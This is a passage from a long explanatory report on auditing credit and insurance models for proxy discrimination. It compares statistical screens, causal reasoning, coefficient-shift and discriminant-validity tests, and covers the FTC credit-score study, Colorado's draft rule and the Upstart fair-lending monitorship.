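| Smooth ramp | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.315 | 0.80 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.147 | 0.61 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.014 | 0.19 |

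Correlation and AUC barely detected the pocket, a band in which nearly everyone belonged to the group, so an auditor relying on either would have cleared the attribute. Mutual information and Cramér's V detected the pocket, but both were low for the rare value. Only Sharma's statistic was similar for all three.

The comparison favours his test in one respect, because the pocket lined up with one of the test's ten bands. If the pocket had been split evenly between two bands, the group's share of each would have been only about 54%, and the test would have missed it. Sharma suggests using overlapping bands to avoid this problem, though this requires many more comparisons.

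The test is also somewhat conservative. Attributes built to have a Bayes factor of exactly 19 had average scores between 0.74 and 0.81, just below the threshold, probably because the experiments use a low estimate of each share to allow for chance.

### Husbands, wives and countries of birth

The Adult dataset contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and researchers often use it to test methods for making models fairer. Weerts and colleagues screened it for attributes linked to sex and race, using mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's relationship to the householder had the highest score for sex, at 0.271, and country of birth had the highest for race, at 0.094. An auditor who looked only for scores close to 1 would have dismissed both attributes.

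They then counted how often each pair of values occurred together. Of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband", all but one were men, and of the 2,331 recorded as "wife", all but three were women. The overall score was low because the other categories, such as "own child" and "not in family", included many people of both sexes.

Sharma's test, with B = 19, directly flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged work in private households for women, who held 94% of those jobs. For race, it flagged birth in Jamaica or Haiti for Black people. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, it flagged birth in nine countries or territories, including the Philippines, China, India and Vietnam.

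Mutual information gives a misleading ranking of these countries. Being born in the United States had a higher score for the Asian and Pacific Islander group (0.035) than being born in the Philippines (0.019). Yet 95% of people born in the Philippines belonged to the group, compared with 1% of those born in the US. The US scored higher because about 90% of the people in the data were born there, and they were less likely than others to belong to the group. A screen that ranked values by mutual information would put the United States above all nine birthplaces that the test flagged.

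The test's results also need careful reading, because the share at which a value is flagged depends on how common the group is in the data. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic for people whose race was recorded as "other", although only 20% of those born there were in that category. That was a high share for a group that made up just 0.8% of the data. The test flagged nothing for white people, who made up 86% of the data, because a value would have needed a white share of 99.1% to qualify.

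### Attributes that reveal a group only in combination

A single-column screen misses complex proxies, which are combinations of attributes. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys and later admitted girls too. Attendance at the school and year of graduation may each reveal little about a person's sex, but together they can identify people who must be men because they graduated before the school admitted girls.

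In the loan data, 90% of applicants who live in the south and lack the qualification are protected-group members. The two attributes are independent within each group, so their Bayes factors multiply, giving the combination a Bayes factor of 9. A third attribute of the same strength, also independent within each group, would raise it to 27, well above 19, although each attribute alone has a Bayes factor of only 3.

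| Measure | Postcode or qualification alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Highest group share | 75% | 90% |
| Highest Bayes factor | 3 | 9 |
| Mutual information | 0.19 bits | 0.33 bits |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correct guesses | 75% | 75% |

The choice of score matters in the last row. An auditor who guessed each applicant's group would be right 75% of the time with either attribute alone or with both together. Adding the second attribute makes the auditor more certain about some applicants but leaves only a 50% chance of being right about those who have just one of the two attributes. Someone who counted only correct guesses would conclude that combining the attributes added nothing.

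An analyst who suspects a particular combination of attributes can test it as a new attribute, such as "attended the school before it admitted girls". For combinations nobody has thought of, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the group from all the attributes together. They recommend the same type of model as the one under audit. A simple regression might miss a pattern that a neural network could use.

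Ceccon and colleagues trained such models on several datasets. Using all the other attributes in the Adult data, the models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93. Race was harder to predict in COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, where the AUC was 0.69. The highest AUC, 0.998, was for predicting sex from chest X-rays, which have no columns for an auditor to inspect one by one.

A high AUC shows that the attributes contain information about the protected group, but not which ones carry it. To find out, an auditor can follow Ceccon and colleagues, who repeatedly removed the attribute most strongly correlated with the group and retrained the model until it did no better than guessing. If the score falls sharply after one or two removals, a few attributes carry most of the information. If it falls slowly, the information is spread widely and deleting a few columns will not remove it. A low AUC is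 less informative, because nearly everyone in a small subset of the data may still belong to the group.

An outside review of Upstart's lending model shows the limits of screening attributes one at a time. Two advocacy groups had raised concerns about the company's use of educational data, and they and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) found that the model's inputs, taken individually, did not appear to be meaningful predictors of race or national origin. But the monitor could not assess the combinations that the model formed internally, so it could not rule out proxies. It also found a substantial gap in approvals between Black and white applicants, so inputs can pass individual screening even when approvals differ by race.

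Sharma's test has the same limitation. He acknowledges that several attributes can each fall below T but together reveal the group, and suggests relying on tests of the gap in outcomes to address this risk.

### What estimated labels do to a screen

Errors in estimated labels usually make an attribute look less revealing than it is. Sharma gives the example of an estimator that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every true member of a group and 0.1 to everyone else. In a region where 95% of people are members, the estimated share is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The test would then miss an attribute it should flag if B = 19 and the group is half the population.

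He suggests lowering the threshold to match, in this case from 0.95 to 0.86. This requires the estimator's average score for members and for non-members, which the auditor needs a sample of people whose group is known to calculate. The correction also assumes that the estimator's errors are unrelated to the attribute under test.

That assumption fails badly when an auditor tests postcodes with labels derived from postcodes. If the auditor of the loan data again uses south and north as stand-ins for the two groups, postcode will have a correlation of 1 with the labels because they are the same variable, whereas its true correlation with group membership is 0.5.

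The qualification will seem less closely linked to the protected group than it is. Of the 1,600 applicants without it, 1,000 live in the south, so the protected group's estimated share is 62.5% instead of 75%. The correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Sharma's correction works for the qualification here because the labelling errors are unrelated to it within each group. At B = 3, the correction lowers the threshold from 75% to 62.5%, so the qualification just reaches it, as it would with correct labels. No such correction can fix the result for postcode.

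BISG uses surnames as well as addresses, so the effect would be weaker than in this extreme example, but Sharma warns that his correction fails for BISG too. An auditor who wants to test postcodes needs labels from another source, such as a sample of applicants who have reported their own race. If the lender is not allowed to hold that information, a trusted third party might be. Xin and colleagues describe this as a more reliable alternative in many cases.

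The same labels can distort the gap in outcomes, in either direction. Xin and colleagues matched their North Carolina voters to average local car insurance premiums. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when using reported race, and $3.42 higher when using estimated race. Mixing up some Black and white voters should by itself have reduced the difference to about $1.71. But the errors depended on the racial make-up of each ZIP code, which was also related to premiums, and this increased the difference by more than the mix-ups reduced it.

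Small-business loans show the opposite error. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites an analysis in which BISG probabilities gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, while image-based estimates of race gave 2.3. Assigning each person to a single group instead of using probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the direction of the error then depends on the cut-off the analyst chooses.

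### Small regions and many comparisons

Small regions can appear linked to a protected group by chance. If half the population belongs to the group, five people chosen at random will all be members about once in 32 tries. An auditor who examined 100 random regions of five people would expect about three to contain only members.

In the Adult data, for example, all 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubted that a court would accept birth in Laos as inextricably linked to race, partly because there were so few cases. Sharma left out countries with fewer than 30 people in the data for a similar reason.

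For larger regions, Sharma recommends comparing T with a low estimate of the group's share, chosen so that the true share has only a 5% probability of being lower. For the southern applicants in the loan data, this estimate is about 73%. At B = 3, the test would then no longer flag postcode or the qualification, although both reach the threshold exactly with the observed share of 75%.

This precaution allows for chance in one region, but a screen checks many regions and picks the highest result. If ten independent regions all had true shares exactly at the threshold, at least one lower estimate would still exceed it about 40% of the time. Checking combinations of attributes makes this worse, because twenty yes-or-no attributes form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and the auditor may want to check each for several protected groups. The standard remedies are to require stronger evidence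 as the number of comparisons grows and to confirm any findings on data that the search did not use.

### Setting thresholds

Flagging every attribute with a statistically significant link to the group is unreliable, because significance depends on the size of the sample as well as the strength of the link. With 3,200 loan applications, any correlation above about 0.035 is significant at the usual 5% level. With a million, a correlation of 0.002 would be enough, and nearly every attribute would be flagged. In a very small sample, even a strong link might not be significant.

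In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) analysed quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois to test whether the weight on a pricing factor changed when they added race to the analysis. A change suggests that the factor was partly standing in for race. After they corrected an error in the usual formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers but exceeded their size threshold for only 16. They used estimated race and data on ZIP codes instead of individuals, so they present the results as an illustration and not as a verdict on any insurer.

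They recommend fixing the threshold and the rest of the design in advance, and allowing three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. A company then cannot pass just because its sample was too small to reveal a problem. An auditor could adapt this to screening by flagging an attribute if the lower estimate of the group's share is above T, clearing it if the upper estimate is below T, and otherwise asking for more data. At B = 3, the auditor would ask for more data on the loan postcode.

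None of this determines how strong a link must be to count. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) finds no clear legal test for using variables that stand in for race, and suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on their "proxy power". Until they do, auditors must choose their own thresholds. Sharma presents a threshold of 19 only as an illustration. He suggests looking at the Bayes factors of attributes that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, and using two thresholds to sort attributes into low, medium and high risk.

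The choice of B can change the result. In census data from California, Sharma found that people without a high-school diploma were more likely to belong to the category "some other race". Their lowest plausible share of that category was 29%. With B = 3, a level that statisticians conventionally treat as worth reporting, the threshold was 28% and the test flagged education. With B = 19, the threshold would have been 72% and the test would not have flagged education.

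Even an attribute strongly linked to a protected group may not count as a proxy. In a later report on Upstart, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax found that some inputs were very likely to predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. It did not class them as proxies, because it found no evidence that their usefulness to the model came solely or largely from predicting age. It still advised Upstart to cap the values of the less traditional inputs so that they would reveal less about age. Sharma has since proposed a more general way of adjusting attributes for the same purpose.

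## Why statistics cannot say which attributes are proxies

In the loan data, holding the qualification is exactly as common as having a northern postcode within each racial group, and both raise an applicant's chance of approval by the same amount.

If someone swapped the headings of the two columns, every number in the table would stay the same, and so would every correlation, Bayes factor and AUC calculated from it. A statistical test that uses only these numbers therefore has to give both attributes the same label.

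Most people would not give the qualification and the postcode the same label. They would accept the qualification as a possible reason for refusing a loan but object to the postcode, because of what they know about qualifications, housing and banks. A definition of "proxy" that covers both attributes, or neither, would avoid the conflict, but it would no longer separate the part of the 30-point gap that the bank can justify from the part it can't.

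Real attributes rarely match this closely, so a test will usually find some difference between them, but the difference may lead auditors to suspect the wrong one. If 80% of the comparison group and 20% of the protected group held the qualification, its correlation with race would be 0.6, while the postcode's would still be 0.5. A screen would then rank the qualification as the more likely proxy, although few people would think this made the postcode a better reason for refusing a loan.

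Repayment records may not help either. Lenders normally see repayment only for the loans they approve, but suppose this bank somehow knew which of all 3,200 applicants would repay, and that these were 90% of those with both attributes, 80% of those with only one and 70% of those with neither. The bank could show that postcodes predict repayment, but the qualification predicts it equally well, overall and within each group, so the two headings are still interchangeable.

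If one of the attributes predicted repayment better, we could tell them apart from the records, but that would not settle the argument. As Hellman points out, predictive value alone does not justify using a proxy for race.

### Different causes, same data

Different histories can also produce the same table. Perhaps landlords in the north turned away members of the protected group, so that race affected where people lived. Or perhaps families from one region settled near the port in the south several generations ago. Family origin would then explain both race and address, and neither would cause the other. Either history could leave 25% of the protected group and 75% of the comparison group in the north.

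The difference matters under some definitions of a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues count an attribute as a proxy only if the protected attribute influences it, so the postcode could qualify in the city with the landlords but not in the city with the port. An auditor with only the loan table could not tell which city it came from.

This limit applies to a family of fairness tests called observational criteria. They use only the joint distribution of the data, meaning how often each combination of race, attributes, decision and outcome occurs. One requires equal approval rates across groups, and another requires this only among people who would repay. If two histories produce the same joint distribution, every observational criterion gives the same result for both.

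Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro pointed out this problem in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which proposed one of the most popular observational criteria. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) also presents two causal graphs that generate the same joint distribution but lead to different judgments about fairness. Kilbertus suggests that analysts spend less time looking for the right criterion and more time discussing what they are willing to assume about how the data arose.

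### What causal discovery can recover

Causal discovery algorithms try to replace some of those assumptions with evidence. They look for attributes that are independent of each other once others are held fixed, and use these patterns to work out which attributes might cause which. On the loan data, a standard algorithm would work roughly as follows:

1. It starts by linking every pair of columns.
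2. It removes the link between race and approval, because applicants with the same qualification and postcode have the same approval rate in both groups.
3. It removes the link between qualification and postcode. Their overall correlation is 0.25, but they are independent within each group.
4. It draws arrows from the qualification and the postcode to approval. Among approved applicants in the comparison group, 88% of the unqualified live in the north, compared with 83% of the qualified. Two attributes that are independent within a group become related in this way among approved applicants if both affect approval.

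From this, an auditor who had never seen the model would learn that race probably has no direct effect on approval, but that both attributes do.

The analysis still does not show the direction of the links between race and the two attributes. The data rule out only the possibility that both attributes affect race, because the two would then be independent overall. Race could affect both the qualification and the postcode, or one of them could affect race, which then affects the other. An auditor can reject any effect on race because earning a certificate or moving house does not change anyone's race, but that knowledge does not come from the data.

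The algorithm also assumes that no two columns share a hidden cause, which would be false in the city with the port. Other algorithms allow for hidden causes but generally leave more links undirected. Kilbertus has developed tools for measuring how much a judgment about fairness could change if hidden causes exist, but an analyst must first supply a causal graph.

### Why a complete causal graph is not enough

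Suppose the auditor knew for certain that race affects the qualification and the postcode, and that both affect approval. The two attributes would occupy matching positions in the graph, so swapping their names would again change nothing else. The graph shows two paths from race to approval, but not which is legitimate.

An arrow from race to qualification in a causal graph can also stand for very different processes. The protected group might have attended worse schools, or examiners might have given its members lower marks for the same answers. Someone who accepts the qualification as a reason for refusing a loan might change their mind on learning about the examiners.

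*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes this judgment an explicit step. In its example, a regulator must approve a bank's lending system, and the bank asks the regulator to treat certain inputs as "allowed", the paper's term for resolving attributes. The system is fair if changing an applicant's race, sex or other sensitive attributes never changes the decision while the allowed inputs stay the same. Chockler and Halpern expect the choice of allowed inputs to be difficult, and suggest that groups who disagree might challenge it in court.

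Chockler and Halpern also propose a statistical test for proxies, which requires that the remaining inputs reveal no more about a sensitive attribute than the allowed inputs already do. Suppose the regulator allows the qualification. Among unqualified applicants, 75% belong to the protected group, but among unqualified applicants in the north only 50% do. The postcode therefore adds information about race. Chockler and Halpern measure the difference in standard deviations. Here it is 25 percentage points, or half a standard deviation, so the postcode fails the test if the regulator's threshold is lower than that.

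If the regulator allows the postcode instead, the same calculation gives the same difference, and the qualification fails the test. An auditor can therefore use the test to find proxies only after someone has decided which attributes are not proxies.

A graph of the bank's model can also omit causes outside the model. Chockler and Halpern describe a system that uses social media to find out which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but in the bank's model the holidays are a separate input. Changing the applicant's recorded religion would not change the holidays, so the bank might not realise that its system was using religion.

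### The coefficient-shift test

Some regulators have tried to identify proxies with a coefficient-shift test, the kind of comparison that Huang and Hooker made for the Illinois insurers. The analyst fits one regression without race and another with it, then compares each attribute's coefficient, which estimates how much the attribute adds to the outcome while the other attributes stay the same. If the coefficient shrinks when race is included, the analyst treats that as a sign that the attribute is a proxy.

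The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) is an influential example. Car insurers were using customers' credit histories to predict the cost of their claims, and Congress wanted to know whether the resulting scores acted as a proxy for race. African Americans were over-represented among low scores, with 26% of them in the lowest tenth. Using the scores raised their average predicted claims by 10%. When the agency added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its models, that increase fell to 8.9%. For Hispanic customers, it fell from 4.2% to 3.5%.

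The agency attributed these small reductions to proxying and concluded that the scores had little effect as a proxy for race. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center objected, in a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), that the report "downplays its own findings about the racial impact" of the scores. Wu meant the whole increase, while the agency's conclusion was about the 1.1 points that disappeared. The agency also said it did not have enough evidence to explain why credit history predicts insurance claims, so the test could not show whether there was a good reason for the remaining 8.9%.

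In 2023, Colorado considered making a similar comparison a legal test for life insurers. The Division of Insurance's draft regulation, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, covers insurers' use of data such as credit scores, shopping habits and home ownership. An insurer would first estimate applicants' race and compare approval rates, controlling for a few factors such as age and tobacco use. If it found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points, it would run two regressions, one with race and one without. Any external attribute whose coefficient changed would count as unfairly discriminatory.

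The draft applies this rule only to external data. Medical history, income, driving records and other "traditional underwriting factors" go into both regressions, but the insurer does not have to act if their coefficients change. So the drafters had decided which attributes could be proxies before anyone ran the test.

Colorado has not adopted the draft. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from reporting on such tests because no testing rule existed yet. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state reissued the bulletin in June 2026 and extended the waiver until it adopts a testing rule.

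The draft also sets no minimum size for the change, although in real data almost every coefficient will move slightly. Huang and Hooker required a change of at least 10%, which they describe as a "researcher judgment". They tested the average cost of claims in a ZIP code this way, but used the same attribute as a legitimate rating factor in a separate test of whether prices differed between neighbourhoods with similar risks.

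### Which attribute stands in for which

The loan data show how much the result of a coefficient-shift test depends on what the auditor includes. These are the coefficients from linear regressions of approval, in percentage points. The race coefficient compares the protected group with the comparison group.

| Attributes in the regression | Qualification | Northern postcode | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
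| Qualification | 37.5 | | |
| Qualification and race | 30 | | −15 |
| Postcode | | 37.5 | |
| Postcode and race | | 30 | −15 |
| Race | | | −30 |
| Qualification and postcode | 30 | 30 | |
| All three | 30 | 30 | 0 |

When the regression includes both attributes, adding race changes neither coefficient. The test therefore does not identify the postcode as a proxy, even though the model's use of it accounts for half of the gap in approvals. The logistic regressions in Colorado's draft would give the same result. The model never receives race, so once a regression correctly accounts for everything the model uses, adding race does not improve the prediction of the model's decisions.

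If the auditor does not have the postcodes, adding race reduces the qualification's coefficient from 37.5 to 30. This 20% fall is twice Huang and Hooker's threshold, so the test flags the qualification. The coefficient falls because it had included part of the effect of the missing postcodes. An auditor who had postcodes but not qualifications would see the same fall in the postcode's coefficient and would flag the postcode.

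Tschantz's more basic objection is that the result depends on which attribute the auditor starts with. In his example, two attributes are each identical to the outcome. Ridge regression, a method that discourages large coefficients, gives either attribute a coefficient of 1 if it is the only one available, and gives each 0.5 if both are. An auditor who starts with one attribute and adds the other will see the first coefficient halve and conclude that the first attribute was a proxy for the second. Starting with the other attribute leads to the opposite conclusion. Tschantz says that the auditor needs knowledge of the subject to choose between these conclusions.

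The loan data have the same problem. Race has a coefficient of −30 on its own, −15 when the auditor adds postcode, and zero when the auditor also adds the qualification. By the logic of the test, race is entirely a proxy for the other two. Nobody would report this finding in a discrimination audit, because the auditor already knows that race is the protected attribute.

The Federal Trade Commission encountered this problem when it studied credit scores and insurance risk. Adding race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model changed the results most for comprehensive insurance, which covers theft. Customers in the lowest tenth of credit scores went from 1.95 times as risky as those in the highest tenth to 1.74 times. But the agency had no good measure of how theft varied from place to place. It warned that race and neighbourhood income might be standing in for local crime, in which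 case some of the apparent proxy effect was an effect of location.

### The discriminant-validity test

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes testing what an algorithm's scores predict instead of examining its inputs one by one. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire for depression should not turn out to be a better measure of anxiety. An analyst names at least one permissible outcome, such as law school grades, and an impermissible one, such as race. The test then has three steps:

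1. Convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities for each outcome separately, using data set aside for this purpose.
2. Measure how far each person's probabilities were from what was true of them.
3. Test whether these errors are reliably larger for the impermissible outcome.

If they are, the algorithm passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the algorithm may have a problem or the sample may be too small to rule one out.

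Coston tested a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed with gender as the impermissible outcome but failed with race. For 91% of students, race was the outcome the model predicted best. A version trained to hide race also failed.

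These results need some caution because 93% of the students were white. A model that knew nothing about any student could give everyone a 93% chance of being white and usually be nearly right, with an average error of about 0.25 on the logarithmic scale that Coston uses. The equivalent error for first-year grades is 0.69, because about half the students are above the median. Race therefore starts with a much lower error than grades, and converting the scores separately for each outcome does not remove this advantage.

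The original model's scores predicted race better than they predicted first-year grades, with an AUC of 0.89 for race and 0.63 for grades, which is further evidence that they revealed race. The evidence against the version trained to hide race is weaker, since its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades.

The choice of outcomes also affects the verdict. Coston applied the test to COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. She treated re-arrest within two years as permissible, and being under 25 and being Black as impermissible. COMPAS did not pass for either impermissible outcome. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the cut-off of 0.025. If she had tested only race, instead of two impermissible outcomes, the cut-off would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed.

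Someone also has to decide whether re-arrest is permissible, which Coston calls "itself debatable" because arrests depend on policing as well as crime. COMPAS could predict re-arrest much better than race and still repeat the effects of biased policing.

In the loan data, an auditor could label the qualification as the permissible outcome and a northern postcode as the impermissible one. The model's scores predict both equally well, so the model would not pass, and swapping the labels would not change that.

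### What statistics can settle

Statistics can rule out some attributes as proxies. If an attribute reveals nothing about race, alone or in combination with the model's other inputs, the model cannot be using it to recover race. Statistical screening can also rank the remaining attributes, so an auditor with limited time can start with the ones that reveal most about race.

Data can also disprove the factual beliefs behind people's judgments. According to one theory, the insurance scores predicted claims only because they revealed race. If so, they would have been useless for comparing two customers of the same race. The Federal Trade Commission found that within each racial and ethnic group, customers with lower scores generally cost insurers more, which disproved the theory.

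The agency's data also showed that differences in neighbourhood income, age and gender explained only part of the gap in scores, which weakens them as a defence of it. The median African American customer was at the 23rd percentile of all scores. After the agency controlled for those three factors, the figure rose only to the 27th. For Hispanic customers, it rose from the 32nd to the 37th. The agency did not have each customer's own income, which could explain more of the gap.

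An auditor can check the bank's reasons in the same way. Suppose the bank says it uses postcodes because people in the north are more likely to repay. If the records show that northern and southern applicants with the same qualification repay equally often, the bank loses that defence. If they show that northerners do repay more often, the bank's factual claim is correct, but someone still has to decide whether it justifies using postcodes.

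## How analysts decide which attributes to treat as proxies

An auditor can make this decision one attribute at a time, by asking the same five questions about every attribute that the screening flagged:

1. What does it measure? A column called "stability" might record how long someone has lived at one address or how often they have changed jobs.
2. Why does it differ between groups? The cause might be discrimination, or something harmless such as where a community first settled.
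3. Why should it bear on the decision? It helps if the attribute predicts the outcome, but the auditor also needs a reason that would make sense to someone the bank refused.
4. Does a more direct measure exist? A lender that guesses at income from job titles could ask for a payslip.
5. Can the person change it? Someone refused a loan because of unpaid debts can pay them off. Someone refused because of where they grew up can do nothing about it.

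Analysts have no formula for turning the answers into a label. An attribute with no good answer to the third question cannot be resolving, because it gives no reason for treating people differently. An attribute with a good answer may still be a proxy if a more direct measure would serve the same purpose, or if the groups differ because of the discrimination the law aims to prevent. An attribute that nobody suspects of being a proxy or offers as a justification is a context attribute.

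The questions overlap with the reasons ordinary people give. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about ten inputs to the COMPAS risk score, such as a defendant's criminal record and school grades. The paper proposed eight properties that might make an input fair or unfair, including its relevance, whether people choose it, whether it causes the outcome and whether group membership causes it. In a pilot survey, 74% of responses cited relevance, more than any other property.

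The researchers could predict more than 85% of people's verdicts on fairness from their ratings of the eight properties. People mostly disagreed about facts, such as whether an input causes reoffending, and weighed the facts in similar ways. This is a good reason to record the answer to each question separately, since data may settle some of the disagreements. However, people who already dislike an input may be quicker to call it irrelevant.

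The survey is less useful as a guide to proxies. The predictions did not improve significantly with the two properties most closely related to discrimination: whether an input widens gaps between groups and whether group membership causes the input. Reviewers who are asked only whether an attribute is "fair to use" may therefore never consider why it differs between groups.

In some fields, an official body has already sorted some of the attributes. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) describes the US Institute of Medicine's 2002 definition of a health care disparity, which covers racial differences in the quality of care except those that result from access-related factors, clinical needs, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of treatment. Some researchers who apply it hold health status equal when they compare Black and white patients, but let socioeconomic status differ. If poorer patients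 receive worse care and Black patients are more often poor, the resulting gap counts as a disparity in their analysis. Lenders have less guidance because, as Relman Colfax notes, US agencies and courts have not clearly defined a close proxy.

### Postcode, credit score and college

These are plausible answers for three attributes that a bank might use to decide on a personal loan:

| Question | Postcode | Credit score | Average earnings of graduates from the applicant's college |
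|---|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Where the applicant lives | How the applicant has handled past debts | How other people from the same college have fared |
| Why does it differ between groups? | Segregated housing | Differences in income, wealth and past access to credit | Unequal access to colleges and unequal pay afterwards |
| Why should it bear on the decision? | No clear reason, even if it predicts repayment | People who repaid past loans are more likely to repay this one | It may indicate future earnings |
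| Is there a more direct measure? | The applicant's own income and debts | Few, though rent payments can help for people who have never borrowed | The applicant's own income, if they are already working |
| Can the person change it? | Only by moving | Slowly, by paying on time | Not after graduating |
| Likely class | Proxy | Resolving | Disputed |

Whether an attribute is labelled a proxy depends on the decision as well as the attribute. A flood insurer has a good reason to ask for a home's postcode, because it shows how close the home is to a river. For that decision, the postcode could be a resolving attribute.

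Most lenders would accept the credit score. An engineer told Black and colleagues that a lender could justify lower scores among Black borrowers by pointing to their higher default rate. That justification answers the third question but not the second. If lenders once denied a group affordable credit, its members may have fallen behind on expensive loans, which lowered their scores and made the next loan harder to get. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues include this kind of vicious cycle among their eight properties. Sharma suggests using accepted attributes such as credit scores as reference points, but acknowledges that his work takes a lender's perspective and does not directly represent applicants' views.

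Reviewers could agree on every answer about the college and still disagree about how to classify it. A young graduate may have almost no credit history, and a lender that considers the average earnings of the college's graduates might approve someone it would otherwise refuse. But that average describes other people, and if employers pay Black graduates less for the same work, it will be lower for a college with many Black students. The lender will then pass that disadvantage on to later applicants from the college. When reviewers cannot agree, the auditor can record the attribute as disputed and later calculate the results under each classification.

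### What to record

A useful record includes the decision, the exact form of the attribute, the screening results, the answers to the five questions with the evidence for each, and the final label. The exact form matters because the year someone graduated reveals much more about their age than whether they graduated more than ten years ago. The record should also list the reviewers, any dissent and the evidence that would change the label. If a bank claims that northerners are more likely to repay, for instance, the label might depend on a check of its repayment records.

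The reviewers should finish the record before anyone calculates how much of the gap each attribute explains. In the loan data, the model's use of postcodes accounts for 15 of the gap's 30 points. A bank that already knows this has a strong incentive to judge postcodes relevant.

### How lenders review their variables

The lenders that Black and colleagues studied follow a rougher version of this procedure. Many first rate each model by how directly it affects customers, so a model that approves loans gets a closer review than one that has little effect on customers. Reviewers then check each model's variables, first by intuition and then statistically, and sort them into the green, yellow and red lists.

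Analysts can follow convention instead of judging each attribute. A lawyer at one bank said the bank often did no statistical testing of models that used only ordinary credit data, partly because "we're not sure what we would change". If reviewers put every familiar variable on the green list, they never have to explain why credit scores differ between groups.

The interviewees also said there were no agreed standards for testing gaps in outcomes. One lawyer said regulators had provided "no concrete, crispy, guidance", and an engineer doubted ever having seen two institutions test for bias in exactly the same way. If a test reveals a gap, the business side usually decides whether to fix it. The fair-lending team can recommend a model with a smaller gap, but an executive can decide that it is not worth the cost. These accounts are about whole models, not lists of variables, but a team that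 cannot get a model replaced may also struggle to get a profitable variable removed.

Lenders often write a memo to justify a model that produces a gap. It lists the variables, the test results and the reasons for rejecting any fairer alternative. Black and colleagues found that this work could turn into "defensive documentation", written to satisfy a regulator rather than to reduce the gap. A record of proxy decisions could also become defensive if it contained only the reasons for keeping each attribute.

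Regulators' inspections were the main reason lenders did any of this. In Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, one of the researchers explains that examiners can visit a bank and ask to see its tests even if they do not suspect discrimination. All the regulated lenders in the study had a fair-lending team, while most organisations outside the system did not. The researchers interviewed nobody from small lenders, so these findings describe larger institutions. Participants may also have presented their work favourably. The interviews took place before the CFPB abolished its effects test, so lenders may now do less.

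### The Upstart monitorship

In the Upstart dispute, outsiders could examine a commercial lending model and publish their findings, which is rare. Upstart's model uses credit records and other information, including education, to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers from historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

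Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the earnings for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial minority. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for the other colleges. This removed the average difference between the two groups, but a college where 60% of students were Black would get no adjustment.

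#### Testing for race

Relman Colfax defined a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes "solely or largely" from its correlation with a protected characteristic. This definition is similar to Prince and Schwarcz's and has the same weakness, because a redlined postcode that also reflected wealth could fall outside it.

The monitor confirmed that Upstart's list of variables contained no protected characteristics, but declined to judge any variable on qualitative grounds. It ran the statistical tests with generic labels in place of most or all of the variables' names. Hiding the names can prevent prejudgement, but then nobody can answer the five questions, because nobody can explain why an unnamed variable should affect a loan.

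The tests used surrogate models, which are simpler models that help an analyst understand a complicated one. Here they predicted race from Upstart's inputs, with BISG estimates as the labels. The monitor measured their performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often it is right when it names someone as a member. The analysis had four steps:

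1. The monitor guessed people's race at random in proportion to each group's size. This gave a baseline F1 score of 0.434.
2. It trained two surrogate models on all the inputs. A logistic regression scored 0.495 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.480.
3. It ranked the inputs by Information Value, a measure of how differently two groups are spread across an attribute's values. It would have investigated any input above 0.3, but all were below 0.1.
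4. It merged overlapping inputs into new variables, then removed the most revealing ones until a surrogate model did no better than the baseline. It had to remove about 200, which suggested that no small set of inputs carried most of the information about race.

The monitor concluded that no single input appeared to be a strong predictor of race or national origin. For comparison, the postcode in the loan data would have an Information Value of about 1.1. To calculate this, analysts take the difference between the two groups' shares of each value, multiply it by the natural logarithm of the ratio of those shares, and add up the results. The south contributes (0.75 − 0.25) × ln 3, or about 0.55, and the north contributes the same amount.

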